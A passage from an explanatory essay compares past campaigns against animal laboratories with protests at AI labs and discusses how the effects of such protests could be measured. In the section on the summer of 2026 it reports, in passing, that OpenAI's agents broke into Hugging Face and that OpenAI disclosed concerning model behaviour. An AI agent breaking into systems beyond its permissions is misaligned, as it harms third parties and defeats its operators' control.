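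The protests had their greatest effect through the planning system. The police objected to Cambridge's planned animal research centre because they expected it to attract more demonstrations. The local council then refused permission, as The Independent's *Cambridge research centre bid thwarted by protest fears* reported. The plan went to a public inquiry. The campaign group Animal Aid (2004) believed Cambridge failed to show at the inquiry that the research was in the national interest. John Prescott, the deputy prime minister, approved the centre anyway at the end of 2003.

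Two months later the university dropped the planned primate research facility. In its official notice, it blamed an unacceptable financial risk, caused largely by planning delays that had "resulted, in part, from the activities of protestors" (*Primate Research Facility at 307 Huntingdon Road*, Cambridge University Reporter, 2004). The cost had risen from £24 million to more than £32 million, partly because of security, according to *Primate centre 'was set to fail'* (Fazackerley, 2004).

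Cambridge also had other reasons to cancel the primate centre. *Cambridge scraps plan for primate experiment centre* (Arthur, 2004) notes that the university was expecting a £19 million deficit over two years, and that its own financial watchdog had complained that nobody had told it the building was for primates. A richer university might have gone ahead. Colin Blakemore, head of the Medical Research Council, thought the project was doomed from the start because the site was exposed, on a main road away from other science buildings. But the protesters caused some of the delay and much of the security bill, so they bear a fair share of the responsibility for the cancellation.

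The benefit to animals is less clear. Wendy Higgins of the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection said the decision would save thousands of monkeys, but that would be true only if nobody did the experiments elsewhere. Blakemore said, "We might have lost the building but we will not lose the science." The Wellcome Trust, which had offered £24 million, said it would go on supporting primate research. Tony Minson, a senior Cambridge official, said the protesters had "won no arguments", but they still got the decision they wanted.

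Activists then turned to Oxford, where the university had begun building a new animal laboratory in 2003. They targeted the construction companies, which pulled out in July 2004 after harassment and arson, according to Laursen in *Oxford Cagey About New Animal Labs*. Work stopped for 16 months.

Oxford went to court, and in November 2004 a judge barred seven groups and one named activist from coming within 50 yards of the laboratory site or 100 yards of employees' homes (Fazackerley, 2004, *Animal rights ruling for Oxford*). The order still allowed a weekly protest. Building resumed in November 2005, but the attacks continued. According to The Independent, attackers burnt down a boathouse and planted a bomb at a sports facility. In February 2006 several hundred people marched in Oxford in support of the laboratory, as part of a campaign started by a 16-year-old. The laboratory opened on 11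 November 2008 (Dolgin, *Oxford opens animal lab*).

Cambridge had a deficit and had not started building its laboratory, whereas Oxford's was half finished. The government supported both projects, so its support can't explain the different outcomes. It was probably easier for protesters to stop a project before construction began, especially when the university was already worried about the cost.

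The two campaigns also helped lead to a crackdown. When Cambridge withdrew, Mark Matfield of the Research Defence Society, which spoke for scientists who use animals, asked for tougher laws. The government started drafting them within months of the shutdown at Oxford, according to Pincock's *Oxford resumes building animal lab*. The biologist Nancy Rothwell complained, in the Science Media Centre's *Scientists respond to news of primate research centre turnaround*, that a tiny minority had prevailed although more than 90% of the British public supported using animals in medical research. Support was usually that high only in surveys that attached conditions, such as that no alternative existed. Still, most people did not side with the activists, which made it easy for politicians to act against them.

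### The campaign against Huntingdon's suppliers

Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS) tested drugs and chemicals on animals for other companies. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) began in November 1999 with the aim of closing HLS's laboratories. Its distinctive tactic was to target the businesses HLS relied on, such as insurers and banks, because they had much less reason than HLS to put up with trouble.

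Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty's (SHAC) campaign against the animal testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences (HLS) worked very well for a while. Marsh, an insurance broker, stopped acting for HLS in December 2002, and its auditor, Deloitte, left two months later. The High Court's *Daiichi UK Ltd & Ors v Stop Huntington Animal Cruelty & Ors* (2003) attributes both departures to a campaign of harassment and intimidation. It also describes how people targeted five Japanese customers of HLS and their staff in Britain by sending them excrement, smashing windows, planting hoax bombs and circulating letters that falsely accused directors of being paedophiles. The lawyer for three of SHAC's organisers accepted that senior employees had suffered harassment.

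Huntingdon Life Sciences survived, partly because the government helped it. The Bank of England gave it an account when no commercial bank would, and a government department arranged its insurance. In 2015 the company took the name Envigo after merging with another company.

Parliament also created a new offence in section 145 of the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*. It covers people who, "with the intention of harming an animal research organisation", use unlawful acts or threats to make others break or avoid contracts with it. Understanding Animal Research's *Outlawing animal rights extremism* says that a coalition including the Research Defence Society had campaigned for such a law, and that ministers announced the amendment days before the bill's third reading. Corporate Watch, which is critical of the law, calls it a direct response to the activists' success in targeting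 companies linked to animal testing. The two accounts are compatible, since the activists' success had alarmed the scientists.

In March 2007, a High Court judge said that unlawful acts against HLS had become less frequent, and attributed this to the passage of time, an existing court order and the new police powers (*Huntingdon Life Science v SHAC*, 2007). Several SHAC campaigners later admitted conspiring to blackmail companies linked to HLS, according to BBC News' *Sentencing of Huntingdon Life Sciences hate campaigners*. In the United States, a jury convicted six SHAC activists in March 2006, and Congress widened the law on attacks against animal businesses that November.

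The new offence worried people well beyond SHAC. The Register (2008) called the case against Sean Kirtley disproportionate. He was sentenced to four and a half years for coordinating a small group that campaigned against Sequani, another testing company. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction in 2009, after he had spent more than a year in prison. The crackdown on activists who sent hoax bombs could thus also lead to prison for campaigners who had never done so.

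SHAC's record doesn't show that pressure on suppliers works without threats, although it is often cited as proof that such pressure works in general. Some suppliers, such as insurers, may have left HLS because of threats against their staff, and nobody can say how many would have left if they had faced only letters, boycotts and pickets.

### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Protesters outside AI labs have no university to appeal to. MIT and Stanford could give up their weapons laboratories and continue their other work, but building frontier models is Anthropic's and OpenAI's main business. Google is the closest equivalent to a university, since it could in theory sell DeepMind. If it did so to escape protests, the result would probably resemble what happened to SRI, where the same people did the same research for a different owner.

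Government support greatly helped both laboratories withstand protests. Livermore's only customer was the government, which wanted nuclear weapons and could pay for as many police as it needed. Ministers were willing to find HLS a bank. The American government also buys from the AI labs, but it doesn't depend on any one of them as it does on Livermore. A single AI lab could therefore lose official protection much more easily than a weapons laboratory, as Anthropic did after a dispute with the Pentagon.

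The campaign at Cambridge succeeded against one building. AI labs have offices in several cities and train their models in data centres far from any of them, so blocking a door in San Francisco stops very little research. A planned data centre is more like the primate centre, because it needs planning permission, its neighbours may object, and delay makes it more expensive. Local opponents who care mostly about water or electricity bills might do more to slow AI development than people who fast outside an office. But a company can usually build somewhere else, so it would take many successful local campaigns to affect the whole industry.

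Researchers can move more easily than buildings. Stanford's engineers took their contracts with them when they left, and AI researchers could likewise take their skills to a rival. Insiders can also help protesters by leaking information, as they apparently did at SRI. The leaked evidence made the Stanford students' complaint hard to dismiss, which their slogans alone had not done.

Public sympathy is harder to compare. Animal rights activists had to argue against medical research, which most people think might one day save their lives. AI companies promise cures as well, but their critics can also appeal to people who fear for their jobs. The campaigners against HLS never had that advantage, and the AI companies' critics could lose it quickly. The British government found it easy to legislate against animal rights activists partly because a few of them had terrified people, and the attack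 on Altman's home gave politicians a similar excuse to legislate against AI protesters.

SHAC's approach, without the crimes, would probably be harder to use against AI labs. The labs depend heavily on a few suppliers, particularly for advanced chips and computing power, but those suppliers would lose more by dropping a lab than Marsh would by dropping HLS, which had little effect on its business. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, would be giving up its best customers, and Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic as well as renting it computers. An insurer or an auditor might be easier to persuade, but even an auditor would hesitate to drop a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Lawful pressure on suppliers might still win smaller concessions, such as a contract that requires a lab to publish its safety tests.

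AI safety writers looking for precedents have discussed decisions to hold back technologies more often than protests at laboratories. Katja Grace, who later demonstrated outside Anthropic, argued in a 2022 essay that societies have often declined to pursue technologies that looked valuable, including human cloning and geoengineering. Scott Alexander, who was more cautious, compared AI safety researchers that year to environmentalists who went to the same parties as oil executives. He set out the case for staying on good terms with the labs, since researchers could lose their influence in an open conflict.

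The laboratory cases give both Grace and Alexander some support. Grace is right that research can be stopped, but cloning and geoengineering had few rich customers, while missile guidance had a very rich one, and AI is closer to missile guidance in that respect. SRI is the best example of what worries Alexander, since the university's critics ended up with less influence over SRI's research than before. But those critics had spent years asking politely through committees, which changed almost nothing until students occupied a building.

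## Can the effects of these protests be measured?

The effects of these protests can be measured only partly. Reporters and organisers have counted the crowds, though they often disagree. Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how people react to AI protests or to hunger strikes outside labs. Studies of other movements show that protests sometimes change votes, share prices and opinions, but most of those protests were far bigger. In 2026 the marches coincided with a serious AI accident, a famous resignation and lab chiefs' calls to slow down, and any of these could have caused the changes the protesters wanted.

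### Turnout

Turnout is the easiest outcome to measure, but few of these crowds are easy to compare.

| Date | Place | Estimated turnout | Problem with comparing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | DeepMind, London | 2 | One reporter's visit |
| October 2023 | Parliament Square, London | Under 50 | An organiser's later recollection |
| May 2024 | A government department, London | About 20 | Part of an international day of protest |
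| May 2024 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About a dozen | Part of the same day |
| February 2025 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About 35 | Included a blockade |
| June 2025 | DeepMind, London | 60 to 129 | Highest figure probably counts sign-ups |
| February 2026 | Several labs, London | More than 300 | Two groups shared the organising |
| 3 March 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | 36 to 100 | Came days after the Pentagon deal |
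| 21 March 2026 | Three labs, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | The organiser's figure |
| 11 July 2026 | Three labs, San Francisco | 200 to 400 | Wide range |
| 17 September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | Two dozen or more | A Thursday morning |
| 20 October 2026 | OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | One of many walkouts |
| November 2026 | London | Hundreds | No exact count |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic, San Francisco | 36 to 120 | Planned in a couple of days |

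Attendance estimates differ partly because they count different things. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, about 300 people were present at the peak of the London march in February 2026, while one of the organising groups claimed 500 for the whole day. The same article says the DeepMind protest of the previous summer drew "just a few dozen", fewer than any other estimate. For the San Francisco march in March, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives a range from a few dozen to a couple of hundred. Comparing the lowest estimate for one year with the highest for the next could greatly exaggerate growth.

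Even so, London's crowds have clearly grown, from a peak of about 60 in June 2025 to about 300 eight months later. But PauseAI organised the second march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI, so some of the growth may have come from that group's supporters.

Protest crowds in San Francisco grew until July and then shrank. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people on 17 September, while Africanews reported "dozens". The march came nine days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and five days after Amodei called for slower progress, which suggests that alarming news alone is not enough to draw a large crowd. Holding the march on a weekday probably reduced turnout, since people with jobs find it easier to march on a Saturday.

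PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to a press report reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week. Some of the 681 may have joined because of the protests, but the figures don't distinguish them from people who had only read about Coxon. PauseAI could have found out by asking each volunteer what prompted them to join.

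Researchers have tested in Hong Kong whether attending one protest makes people more likely to attend the next. J-PAL's *The Role of Protest Experience and Social Networks in Protest Movements* describes how they randomly chose some university students to receive a prompt that indirectly encouraged them to attend the march on 1 July 2017. Those students were more likely to march in 2018, but mainly if many of their classmates had also received the prompt. This suggests that AI protest groups should recruit friends together. But about 50,000 people attended each march, so joining one was a very different experience from standing outside Anthropic with 23 others.

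Money is another explanation for changes in turnout. Irreplaceable, which organised the October walkouts, offered organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. A campaign with paid staff can attract more people even if the public is no more worried than before. But paying organisers doesn't guarantee a crowd, as few people came to OpenAI's office on the day of the walkouts.

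### Press coverage

Trazzi and others have listed outlets that covered the protests, but there seems to be no systematic count. *Go mobilize? Lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, an essay comparing the AI protests with those against genetically modified crops, concludes that both received far more coverage than one would expect for such small protests. That is believable, since newspapers interviewed three hunger strikers at length. The evidence would be stronger if someone had compared them with protests of the same size on other issues, including the many that got no coverage.

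To credit a protest with increasing coverage of AI risk, a researcher would need to estimate how much coverage there would have been without it. This is difficult for the September 2025 strikes because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September, while Reichstadter was still fasting, and its publisher was also trying to get journalists to write about extinction. A count of articles for the whole month would include coverage prompted by the book as well as the strikes. A researcher could look at the first two weeks separately, or count only articles that mentioned a striker, though some of those articles might have covered AI risk anyway.

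Attention can also fade before it helps the protesters' cause. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, using Twitter posts, Google searches and large surveys. Posts and searches about the protesters' issues rose sharply when a wave began but returned to normal within two weeks.

A researcher could test Callender's claim that a long fast would be bad press for Anthropic by checking whether articles about his strike criticised the company or mostly discussed his health. Pull the Plug's most popular video, of a member interrupting an AI conference in London, received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Some of those people may have changed their minds, but most probably liked it because they already agreed.

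### Public opinion

Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already agree with the protesters that AI is moving too fast, but the issue isn't yet very important to them, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Polling people only on whether they support slower development could therefore miss the change protesters most need, which is for more people to vote or write to politicians because of the issue.

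The closest thing to a direct test is *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of people who attended a discussion of AI risk at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI, developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The reported statistics suggest that roughly 90 people gave usable answers to the main questions. The change was large, but the audience had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group. They had also listened to a speaker and a conversation, whereas someone passing a protest might see only a few words on a placard.

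#### How many people would a poll need?

Suppose 50% of the public support a pause, and a picket raises this to 52%. A pollster asks one random group before the picket and another afterwards. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares before and after. The figure 7.85 comes from two conventional choices. The pollster accepts a 5% risk of announcing a change when there was none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. With 0.50 and 0.52, the answer is about 9,800 people in each group, or nearly 20,000 altogether.

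| Real change in support | People needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | About 390 |
| 50% to 55% | About 1,600 |
| 50% to 52% | About 9,800 |
| 50% to 51% | About 39,000 |
| 50% to 50.1% | About 3.9 million |

Ordinary polls have 1,000 or 2,000 respondents. Two polls of 1,000 people each would detect the two-point rise only about one time in seven, so the picket might have worked even if they showed no significant change. If they showed a six-point jump, most of it would probably be due to chance or other news.

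Two points is also a high estimate for the effect of one picket. If one adult in 100 heard about it and one in ten of those changed their mind, national support would rise by 0.1 points. Detecting that change would require interviewing nearly eight million people, which no pollster would do.

Surveying the same people before and after a picket takes fewer respondents than surveying two separate groups, because stable differences of opinion cancel out. If only one person in ten changed their answer in either direction, about 2,000 people would be enough to detect a two-point rise. But respondents may also have seen other news between the surveys, so even a very precise measurement wouldn't show that the picket caused the rise.

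#### Big protests that changed little

Gethin and Pons had far more data than this. One of their surveys covered about 1,000 Americans a day for a year and a half, some 500,000 people. They looked for sudden changes when a wave of protest began, then compared counties with many protests to counties with few. They estimated effects close to zero on opinions and voting intentions for most of the movements. The exception was Black Lives Matter after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, and even those results varied with the method.

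Size doesn't explain the exception, since the Women's March of 2017 had more than four million participants and didn't consistently shift opinion. The smallest movements in the study had fewer than 30,000 recorded participants each, which could still be 70 times as many as marched in San Francisco in July 2026. The AI marches are unlikely to have changed national opinion when most of these movements did not.

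This is evidence against one way that protests might work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a small group can influence a company's staff, since Gethin and Pons studied the general public. Connor Huff and Dominika Kruszewska, political scientists who tested reactions to demonstrations, occupations and bombings, think tactics matter most for new organisations and for issues on which people have not settled their views, according to Epicenter's *Banners, Barricades, and Bombs*. AI protests fit both descriptions better than gun control protests do.

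#### What rain can show

A study of the Tea Party, the American conservative movement, had a much more encouraging result for protesters. Andreas Madestam and three other economists compared counties where it rained on 15 April 2009, when the movement held rallies across the country, with counties that stayed dry. Rain kept people at home. After the economists adjusted for how likely rain was in each county, whether it actually rained was close to random, so the wet and dry counties should otherwise have been similar.

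"Do Political Protests Matter?", a study of the 2009 Tea Party rallies, found that counties where it didn't rain on the day had larger rallies and voted more Republican in the 2010 congressional elections. It estimated that each additional protester led to seven to 14 more Republican votes. The rallies probably did this by starting local groups that kept campaigning, since one person attending a rally is unlikely to persuade that many voters.

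The method needs many rallies on the same day and a measurable outcome in each place, so it can't be used on a single protest outside Anthropic. Irreplaceable's walkouts in 50 cities and colleges in October 2026 would be a better candidate, although the crowds may have been too small for rain to make much difference. AI protesters also have no party of their own, so it isn't obvious who would gain any votes their protests produced.

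### Extreme tactics

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested whether extreme protests reduce support for a movement. They define extreme tactics as highly counter-normative, disruptive or harmful to others, such as blocking traffic or damaging property. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports that people who read about such tactics in animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests supported the cause less because they identified less with the protesters. The version published in 2020 covers six experiments, and in five of them people supported the cause itself less.

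Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* describes a study in which extreme protests, compared with moderate ones, increased people's concern about climate change and their intention to act, without reducing support for the broader cause. Protests about superintelligence may have a different effect. People who already hold a firm view of climate change may dislike a protester without changing their minds about the climate, but most people know much less about superintelligence, so their opinion of the protesters might affect their opinion of the argument more.

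Experiments usually measure reactions within minutes. Social Change Lab, a British protest research group, found an initial backlash against disruptive animal rights protests. Its later research suggests the backlash doesn't last, according to its paper *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals*.

A blockade of Anthropic's doors resembles some of these tactics, though it inconveniences a few hundred office workers instead of thousands of drivers. PsyPost's *New study reveals public's feelings on climate protest tactics and targets* reports that Americans in one survey rated sit-ins, boycotts and marches among the most appropriate of 16 climate protest tactics. But people can find a tactic acceptable without being persuaded by it.

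It is unclear whether findings about blocked roads apply to hunger strikes, which are unusual but don't harm or delay anyone else. Historical records are also hard to draw conclusions from. *Starving for change* (2008) examines hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004 using the New York Times and two other news sources. A strike that no newspaper reported would be missing from such data, which makes hunger strikes look better at attracting attention than they are. Hunger strikes also become more common in periods of widespread protest, as The Nation's *Starving for Justice* notes, so a concession that follows one may have been caused by other events.

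### The radical flank effect

Activists who accept that a blockade makes them unpopular sometimes argue that it helps their more moderate allies. The radical flank effect is the change, positive or negative, that a movement's extreme wing causes in support for its moderate wing. For example, Stop AI might make PauseAI look reasonable by comparison, or it might make everyone who worries about AI look dangerous.

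The best-known recent evidence that disruptive protest can help comes from Just Stop Oil, which blocked the M25, London's ring road, for several days in November 2022. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after the protests for Social Change Lab. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to about 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have increased their support for Friends of the Earth.

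This change is nearly the same size as the one in the polling example, and the researchers could detect it because they surveyed the same people again. The study's weakness is that it had no unexposed group, since everyone in Britain could have heard about the blockade. The annual UN climate conference was also taking place in Egypt. The link with awareness is some evidence that the blockade caused the change, but people might have become more aware of both groups because they followed climate news closely that week.

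Experimenters solve this problem by choosing at random who reads about the radicals. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about a British campaign for sustainable university catering (485 participants) and an American campaign against fracking (455). In the British experiment, the presence of radicals increased support for the moderates. In the American one, it reduced support for the radicals instead. People who already sympathised with the anti-fracking cause reacted more strongly to the campaign's tactics.

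Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg published two larger experiments in 2022, with 2,772 participants in total. Radicals again made people more supportive of moderates in the same movement, but only through their tactics, not their demands. On that evidence, Stop AI would help PauseAI more through its blockades than through the group's call for a permanent ban.

But onlookers must be able to tell the two groups apart. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements, where the distinction is clearer. Participants in an experiment learn which group is which from an article written for that purpose. Most people have never heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, and the names don't make the difference clear. When two rallies with very different rules met outside Anthropic in November 2026, several headlines mentioned only the arrests.

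None of this research shows that violence against a lab would help moderates. After the attack on Altman's home, Transformer quoted people online who joked about it and offered to pay the suspect's bail. Those people chose to comment, so their posts are weak evidence of public opinion.

### Employees' choices

Nobody has published a before-and-after survey of staff at a lab that protesters picketed. The evidence is mainly conversations outside the offices, resignation letters and signatures on open letters.

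Company records of how many people left would be poor evidence of a protest's effect. If a lab had 5,000 employees and 1% normally left each month, about 50 people would leave in a typical month, but chance alone would often make it 43 or 57. If a picket persuaded five engineers to resign, the total would still look normal. It would be much better evidence if those five engineers each said that the picket had changed their minds, although people don't always know why they changed their minds.

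The Harvard survey gives a reason to expect protests to have small effects on staff. People who were already familiar with the subject changed their estimates less (the correlation between familiarity and the size of the change was −0.38), and lab employees are about as familiar with the arguments as anyone. A protest might still affect what employees are willing to say or do without changing how dangerous they think AI is, but the study did not measure that.

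A researcher could send anonymous questionnaires to staff at an office with a picket and at one without, both before and after the picket. Staff opinion at the two offices would need to have been following similar trends beforehand. Activists have chosen labs because their staff worry about safety, so comparing Anthropic with xAI only after a protest would mostly measure existing differences between the companies.

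### Company policy and law

Labs publish many of their policies, so changes are easy to see, but the reasons for them are much harder to find out. There are only a few labs, each changes its policies for several reasons at once, and protesters usually arrive when a decision is already controversial.

To judge whether a protest influenced a decision, historians look for evidence of how the decision was made, such as emails, minutes or a manager's account of what was said. The order of events can at least rule out some explanations. The crowd outside OpenAI on 3 March 2026 gathered a day after the company had announced its new Pentagon terms, so that protest could not have prompted the announcement.

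Statistics on laws and public policy have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites a study which found that American states with more climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, after allowing for residents' political ideology. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in the answer. States with fewer coal mines might have had both lower emissions and residents who felt freer to protest, so the protests may not have reduced emissions at all.

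#### The crowded summer of 2026

Other events happened within days of the 2026 AI marches and could also have caused a political change credited to the marches, a problem called confounding.

A poll taken in June and repeated in August would have captured any effect of the July march in San Francisco together with the effects of several other events. Ten days after the march, OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION*. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. The lab employees' letter about pacing AI appeared on 28 July.

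There is some direct evidence of what prompted Lieu's bill. His press release cited the Hugging Face incident and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". He may have had other reasons that he left out, but the marchers can't claim much credit without evidence that they influenced him.

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, argues that effective altruists coordinated the calls for a slowdown through a network of donors and nonprofits. Its evidence is largely shared funders and former jobs, which doesn't prove there was a plan. But even ordinary cooperation within a movement would make the protests' effects harder to measure. If the same donors help pay for a march and a lobbying campaign, both may grow in the same month, and a researcher could easily wrongly credit the march for the lobbying campaign's success.

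The effects of protest in September are also hard to isolate, because Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and a march all happened within ten days. OpenAI had also disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Africanews. Causation could again run in both directions, since bad news brings people to protests, and protests may make journalists pay more attention to bad news.

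Gethin and Pons tried to reduce this problem by looking separately at six movements that no particular event had triggered. The July 2026 march might qualify, because it took place before the public knew about Hugging Face. Most AI protests would not, because PauseAI has timed them for summits and product launches, and Ban RSI chose the day Anthropic went public. This timing made sense for publicity, but it makes the protests' effects harder to isolate.

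Comparing cities would help only a little. San Francisco had marches while most American cities didn't, but many of the people who build AI live in San Francisco, and they would have reacted differently to the news anyway. People in Ohio could also watch the marches on their phones. If the marches changed opinion equally in both places, the comparison would show no effect.

### Anthropic's share price

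Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, and on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, the company was briefly worth $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*. Other press reports that day valued it at roughly $1.7 trillion. The share price can't show whether investors considered the protesters outside and decided they didn't matter.

In a 2007 paper, Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990. They found that share prices fell by about 0.4 to 1% on average around the time of a protest, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Protests had more effect when they concerned workers or customers and when newspapers covered them extensively. They had less effect on companies that had already received a lot of coverage, presumably because investors had other information about those companies.

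To find an effect like this, researchers use a share's past prices to work out how it normally moves with the market. They then predict how its price would move on the day of the protest and compare that with the actual movement. Anthropic had no past prices on the stock exchange, so nobody could make this prediction.

A 1% effect on a $1.7 trillion company would be $17 billion, much less than the gap of about $300 billion between the two reported valuations. King and Soule could detect small effects because they averaged hundreds of protests. If a typical share moves 2% on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, averaging 342 cases reduces that noise to about 0.1%. For a single protest, the noise stays at 2%, and it is normally much greater on a company's first day of trading.

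New shares also tend to rise on their first day of trading. First-day gains for American initial public offerings since 1980 have averaged nearly 20%, partly because banks set the offer price low enough to be sure of selling every share. If Anthropic's shares would have risen 20% without the protest and rose 19% with it, the protest would have cost shareholders billions of dollars even though the price went up.

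Investors also had other news to consider. Africanews mentions nervous markets, warnings of a technology bubble and the prospect of tougher scrutiny from a Democratic-led Congress in 2027. OpenAI had reportedly postponed its flotation until 2027, which might have left more money for Anthropic. Investors had already read the warnings about existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus, and Stop AI had protested outside two days earlier, so any effect of the protests on the price might have come before trading began.

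A fall in the share price wouldn't have proved that the protests worked either. Investors could have been worried about a bubble, and most of the demonstrators wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, which a lower price would not have given them.

### What organisers could test

The organisers could easily answer some of these questions. They could count the crowd at the same point in every march, publish the method, and ask a random sample of marchers how they had heard about the march and whether they had come to an earlier one. Without such a survey, 200 people at each of two successive marches might be the same people or a completely different group.

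Rogers, Özden and colleagues studied the effects of a 2023 protest in which the animal rights group Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National, a British horse race. They combined national polls with the group's own records of new activists, donations and press coverage, and found mixed results. The records mattered because a protest can bring in recruits while annoying the public, and polls alone would miss the recruits.

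Survey experiments would be the best way to study hunger strikes. A researcher could randomly assign people to read an article about Callender's fast, an article about a march with the same demand, or neither. About 1,600 people in each group would be enough to detect a five-point difference in support. The effect should be easier to detect than in a national poll, where hardly anyone has heard of Callender. A second survey a month later would show whether the effect had lasted.

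PauseAI could also pick twenty suitable towns, randomly choose ten for a picket, and compare how many people in each group wrote to their representative about AI in the following month. With so few towns, the test could detect only a large effect. It would also leave ten towns without a protest, which may be hard for people who think they have only a year or two left.
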